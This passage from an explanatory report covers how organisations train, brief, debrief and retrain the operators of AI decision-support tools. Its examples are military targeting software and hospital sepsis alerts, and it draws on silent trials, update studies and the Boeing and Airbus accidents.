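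The first of these figures works out at one target about every three minutes. Checkers may have had more than three minutes for each one, because many teams could have worked at once and planners may have studied some targets long before the war. Tom's Hardware relays more worrying claims, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps can do work that once took 2,000. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. There is no evidence that anyone has worked this way, but at that pace a human check could easily become a formality.

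At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not amount to control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Oliverio also reports a call for specialised training of targeting staff. Officials say that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but he would not say directly whether that would always be so.

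Both sides could be right, because an operator can have the formal authority to refuse recommendations and still approve almost all of them. Counting how often operators refuse, and how often those refusals turn out to be correct, would show whether operators do this. The efficiency figures don't include either count. A unit that hits as many targets with far fewer people may have excellent software or may be checking less, and an error count is needed to tell which.

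An organisation can also abandon its checks after it has trained people to make them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* cites reporting in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight until policy changed in October 2023. A source in that reporting said that "we didn't go through them one by one". If this is accurate, operators' understanding of the software would have made little difference, because examining each case was no longer their job.

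### Qualifying operators and units

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend that before a commander relies on AI decision-support software, operators should study and experiment in safe conditions, then gain experience. For systems that support lethal decisions, they suggest a demanding examination before the unit's commander formally qualifies an operator for a particular role. They single out a training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversaw Maven until 2026, as an early leader in certifying users.

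A qualifying examination that measured how fast a crew responds would reward the habits that critics saw in the Patriot crews of 2003. A better one would include several kinds of wrong label, since the spacecraft experiments suggest that people learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have already seen. It would also mark down candidates who reject correct recommendations.

Probasco and colleagues' advice to commanders would make a good start on a syllabus, though they do not offer one themselves. For example, they note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may do badly in Germany. They also warn that if one sensor sends the system a very large amount of data about a single area, both the software and its users may give that area too much weight.

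They also recommend wording predictions carefully. A screen might show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. An operator who reads the second version can ask how many past cases there were. If there were only ten, one different outcome would have changed the figure to 80% or 100%.

Enemies try to spoil military data, a problem that hospital data does not have. Probasco and colleagues note that adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable equipment and may practise active deception. An enemy who discovers which trucks the software mistakes for missile launchers can park those trucks where they will draw fire. An image analyst's knowledge of the software's error patterns could therefore go out of date even if the software stays the same. A nurse's knowledge of the error patterns in sepsis software should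 last until the next update or a change in her patients, because sepsis does not adapt to the software.

This is one reason why Probasco and colleagues don't stop at training individuals. They also recommend that commanders:

- set conditions for using the software, and stop using it if circumstances change
- certify the whole unit's use of the system frequently or continuously, with records of how well it performs
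- appoint an AI safety officer
- document incidents and harms, and share what they learn with developers and other users.

Operators could ask the safety officer in their unit about a strange recommendation, while the nurse on a night shift usually has nobody to ask. These proposals rest on their authors' judgement and on how armed forces manage other dangers, such as weapons and workplace safety. Nobody has tested whether units with an AI safety officer rely on their software more appropriately than units without one.

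Probasco and colleagues want armed forces to publish at least some incident reports so that others can avoid the same mistakes. They expected the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to run the reporting process, which the office was still developing in 2024. The Pentagon has since renamed its AI office, and experts are asking it to give the public the kind of information it used to supply, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

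## Learning after deployment: trial running, debriefs and retraining

Incident reports let people learn from a system's mistakes when nobody has to make an urgent decision. An organisation can create more opportunities like this by running the software on real cases before anyone acts on the output, and by reviewing recommendations once the outcomes are known. If this works, the choice between advance training and on-the-job learning is partly a false one, because Premise 2 only counts against learning during fast-paced work. A nurse, for example, could learn from real cases at a quieter time.

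### Running the system before anyone relies on it

In a trial run, the software processes data from real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. The hospital logs each output and later compares it with what happened to the patient.

Staff at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, watch a new tool run in the background for months, the group's chief health informatics officer, Paul Testa, said in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. The group then turns on live alerts for a few physician leaders, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. By the time it trains everyone else, it has months of its own data to teach from.

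A hospital that trains clinicians on the developer's figures before running a silent trial could teach them to trust a model that does not work on its patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In development, it had a 90% chance of scoring a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these problems, the figure recovered to between 85% and 91% in two further groups of patients.

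A trial run can also give an instructor the error pattern they need. Suppose an emergency department silently runs the earlier alert, which catches 90% of sepsis cases and gives false alarms for 5% of other patients, for three months on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have sepsis. The log will contain 670 alerts, 180 of them right. If 200 of the alerts are for flare-ups of chronic lung disease and 10 of those are right, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true share for such patients is between about 3% and 9%. If there were only 20 such alerts and one was right, the true share could be almost anything up to 25%.

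If the alerts had been switched on and those patients divided among 60 nurses, each nurse would have seen about 11 alerts, three of them for lung disease. That is too few for any nurse to have found the pattern alone, even with perfect feedback.

Trial runs are a sensible way to check and configure software, but operators learn from them only if someone turns the results into a lesson. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and scored them against actual stays. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers used the results of a similar run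 to configure the software and prepare safety documents.

The nurses could also take part in the trial run by writing down whether they suspect sepsis in a sample of patients. The hospital needs these unaided judgements to decide which errors are worth teaching, and they are hard to collect once alerts appear on the screen.

A silent trial run can't show how nurses respond to alerts, because they don't see any. It also delays any benefit from the software. If the alerts cut deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points, as Boussina and colleagues estimated for COMPOSER, a three-month silent run with 200 sepsis patients would mean about four more deaths than using the alerts. That estimate is uncertain, and an untested model could also do harm, but it is a reason to end a silent run once the counts are good enough. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that prospective studies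 of such models' effects, including silent runs, are still scarce.

Practice in a simulator can fill part of the gap. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told TechTarget that clinicians there practise with a tool in a simulated environment, but that they have an hour set aside for it and no pager going off. Vanderbilt therefore also puts staff who already know the tool on the ward when it goes live, so that colleagues can ask them questions.

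### Reviewing decisions once the outcome is known

A *debrief*, which soldiers call an after-action review, is a structured discussion of something the participants have just done. In a debrief on a sepsis alert, the nurse would recall what she saw and why she followed or dismissed the alert, and then learn what was wrong with the patient. Operators usually don't get this feedback in their ordinary work.

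*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 teams and individuals. Performance was on average 0.67 standard deviations better with debriefs, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Teams and individuals gained about equally. In the six samples from real work rather than simulations, the gain was 0.56. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average.

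The paper describes the overall gain as an improvement of about 25%. Its percentages match a change in rank, with an average performer moving from the middle of the comparison group to about the 75th percentile. They don't mean that people got 25% more decisions right.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli studied debriefs in general, not reviews of AI advice, and many of the studies did not assign people at random. They count a discussion as a debrief only if participants work things out for themselves, discuss specific events and draw on more than one source of information, and if the purpose is to learn rather than to judge anyone. An email telling a nurse that last Tuesday's alert was false would be feedback, but not a debrief.

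Debriefs may be especially useful for rare errors, because people can pool their cases. The forty image analysts in the earlier example would find about four confirmed fuel-truck errors a week between them, and they could all see every one at a weekly meeting.

Whoever chooses the cases for a meeting about the sepsis software should include correct alerts that nurses followed and false ones that they rightly dismissed, as well as cases that went badly wrong.

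Much of the necessary data is easy to collect. *Generating Real-World Evidence* lists what a hospital can log once a tool is live, including each time someone accepts, edits or overrides its output. But a count of overrides doesn't show which ones were right. Testa told TechTarget that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts after NYU Langone added the weights behind each recommendation to the first screen. They may have followed more correct alerts, more false ones, or both.

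Nurses will also be less frank if they think the discussion could be used against them. A nurse may not want to admit in front of her manager that she ignored an alert. Hindsight is also a problem, because once everyone knows that the patient had sepsis, the signs look much clearer than they did at two in the morning. The person leading the debrief should ask the nurse what she could see at the time before revealing the outcome.

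### Spreading information before, during and after the task

Miller's displaced transparency leaves open what to tell people at each stage. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, offer guidelines for this, based on their work on a US Air Force system that recommends ways to stop small hostile drones. They divide the information into four stages:

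- *Training* covers the system's design, purpose and intent, as well as which buttons to press.
- *A briefing before each mission* covers how the system will approach this task and what the current conditions mean for it.
- *The display during the task* covers what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. Operators can ask for more or less detail.
- *The review afterwards* goes back over what the system did at different points, so that operators can correct their mental models.

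Hospitals could overlook the briefing more easily than any other stage. At the start of a shift, a charge nurse might say that the laboratory is running two hours late. Nurses who know that the sepsis score is unreliable without a blood count could then work out that low scores will be less reassuring than usual that night. A training course six months earlier could not have told them about the delay, and at handover they still have time to listen.

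Barber and colleagues also propose an experiment that would directly test the case for advance training. One group would get the extra information at all four stages, another would get it at none, and each of the other four groups would miss it at just one stage. The three stages after training would repeat several times, so researchers could see whether people who hadn't received the information in training caught up, and how many mistakes they made in the meantime. Their 2022 paper presents the design but no results. They also warn that some information about the task is so basic that withholding it would make the task impossible.

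### When an update makes a correct idea wrong

An update can make what operators learned in training wrong. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily better. Hatherley adds that if two hospitals update their copies of a model separately, the copies can start to behave differently, so a nurse who moves from one hospital to the other could face the same problem even if neither copy has just been updated.

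Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measured the damage from an AI update in an online game. Workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the correct answer without Marvin, but they earned nothing for that round. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as errors on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

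When the update removed old errors without adding new ones, players did better. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn the pattern of errors.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose that all of the updated Marvin's errors are on boxes the old version got right. Earnings per 100 boxes would then be:

| | Before the update | After the update |
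|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Knows only the old error pattern | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Knows the current error pattern | $3.20 | $3.40 |

After the update, the player with outdated knowledge does worse than one who never learned anything. She rejects advice on 20 boxes where Marvin is now right and accepts it on 15 where it is now wrong. This is the worst case; real updates usually keep some of the old errors.

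New versions of a model can differ a lot from old ones. Bansal and colleagues trained two models to predict which patients would die in hospital, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000. The second ranked patients' risks better, but it was wrong on 60% of the cases that the first got right. With a different type of model, the figure was 24%. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalising them during training, sometimes with little loss of accuracy.

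People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online participants corrected a software agent as it moved around a simple grid, and most then saw the old and new versions side by side. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse. When an update did so, people who watched both versions in the situation they had just corrected chose the better one only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those who watched both in a situation where the two versions' results differed most chose correctly 73% of the time.

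The agent acted on its own instead of advising anyone, and the participants were not experts. But a hospital could easily use the same idea by running a new sepsis model silently alongside the old one and showing its nurses the patients on whom the two disagreed.

### Boeing, Airbus and what pilots no longer knew

Two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues trace the accidents to complications from new software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not told them about the change clearly enough. American investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

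The case is a serious warning to any organisation that changes a system and relies on its operators' earlier training. The pilots were trained, and much of what they knew about earlier 737s was presumably correct for those aircraft. Unlike decision-support software, MCAS controlled the aircraft rather than making recommendations, and better communication would not have fixed the software.

Sending a notice may not be enough either. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to make drivers pay more attention while using Autosteer, it sent a software update with an optional written summary. Kahn and colleagues report that the instructions were easy to ignore.

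The Airbus case is about operators' skills fading even when the software hasn't been updated. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. There were so many warnings that it was hard to tell what was happening. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' abilities by giving them fewer chances to fly in difficult conditions. The crash alone can't show how much any loss of skill contributed, since the display was also at fault.

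The pilots had trouble with flying, not with remembering how the autopilot worked. Operators can lose either their skill at the task or their knowledge of the software. A nurse who remembers that the alert is unreliable for lung disease but is out of practice at examining breathless patients will know when to doubt the alert but won't know what to conclude instead.

### How fast does taught knowledge fade?

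The training experiments described earlier don't show how often operators need refreshers, because the longest gap between training and test was a week. It probably depends on how often their work reminds them of what they learned. If nurses see false alerts for lung disease every month and hear the outcomes, they will probably remember that pattern without a refresher. They are more likely to forget an error that happens once a year, so refreshers should concentrate on the rare errors that do serious harm.

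A hospital can measure for itself how quickly nurses forget the training. It could test a third of its nurses one month after training, another third after three months and the rest after six, using past cases they haven't seen. Testing the same nurses each time would be misleading, because each test also reminds them of the lesson. If scores stay level for three months and then drop, the hospital knows roughly when to repeat the lesson.

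The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reviews new tools after 90 days. It looks at how often clinicians come back to a tool, asks them about it, and checks whether their requests for technical help suggest that they need more training. It also makes one-minute videos in which colleagues explain small updates. This approach is practical, but a nurse who uses a tool every day may be relying on it far too much, so the review should also test whether she can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

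### An illustrative schedule for the sepsis alert

The schedule below is an untested illustration. It uses the imaginary department from the trial run, which has 60 nurses and about 52 alerts a week, of which 14 are right. The software also misses one or two cases of sepsis a week.

| When | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Three months before launch | Runs the software silently, while nurses record their own judgements on a sample of patients |
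| Before a nurse's first use | Gives a one-hour lesson: 20 minutes on the inputs, the threshold and the trial run's counts, then 40 minutes on 20 old cases, including false alerts and missed sepsis |
| On the screen | Shows which values raised the score and which inputs are missing, such as "no blood count yet" |
| At handover | Mentions anything that affects the scores that day, such as laboratory delays |
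| Weekly | Holds an 18-minute debrief on six cases with known outcomes: two alerts that nurses followed, two that they dismissed, and two patients with no alert, one of whom had sepsis |
| Every three months | Recounts the errors and tests some of the nurses on unfamiliar cases |

The lesson covers the error pattern, but the screen does not repeat it, because people in the traffic-light experiment who had already taken the lessons gained nothing from seeing the rules again. The hospital should choose the weekly cases at random within each group and remind nurses how rare missed cases are.

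Retraining would follow if any of these happened:

- The supplier releases a new version, or the hospital changes the threshold.
- The inputs change, for instance because the laboratory adopts a new test or staff start recording observations differently.
- The mix of patients or the way doctors treat sepsis changes.
- The share of alerts that are right moves more than five percentage points from the trial run's 27%.
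- Nurses' test scores fall below the pass mark.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends monitoring for several of these changes, and suspending a model when required inputs are unavailable. If the software is built on a language model, the hospital should also monitor changes to the standing instructions it gives the model. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering a new validation after such changes, and nurses can't learn the new error pattern until someone has done one.

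The five-point limit applies to three months of alerts. In a single week, the number of correct alerts could easily vary between 8 and 20 by chance, and nurses would soon stop paying attention if a hospital retrained them after every bad week. Even a real fall isn't always a problem, because early treatment can make useful alerts count as false.

This schedule doesn't work for software that changes every week. The hospital could ask the supplier to release its changes together a few times a year, but known faults would then remain for longer.

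The training also takes more of a nurse's time after launch than before. If she attended every weekly debrief, she would spend almost 16 hours a year on them, compared with one hour on the first lesson. If she attended one in four and read a short summary of the others, she would spend about four hours a year.
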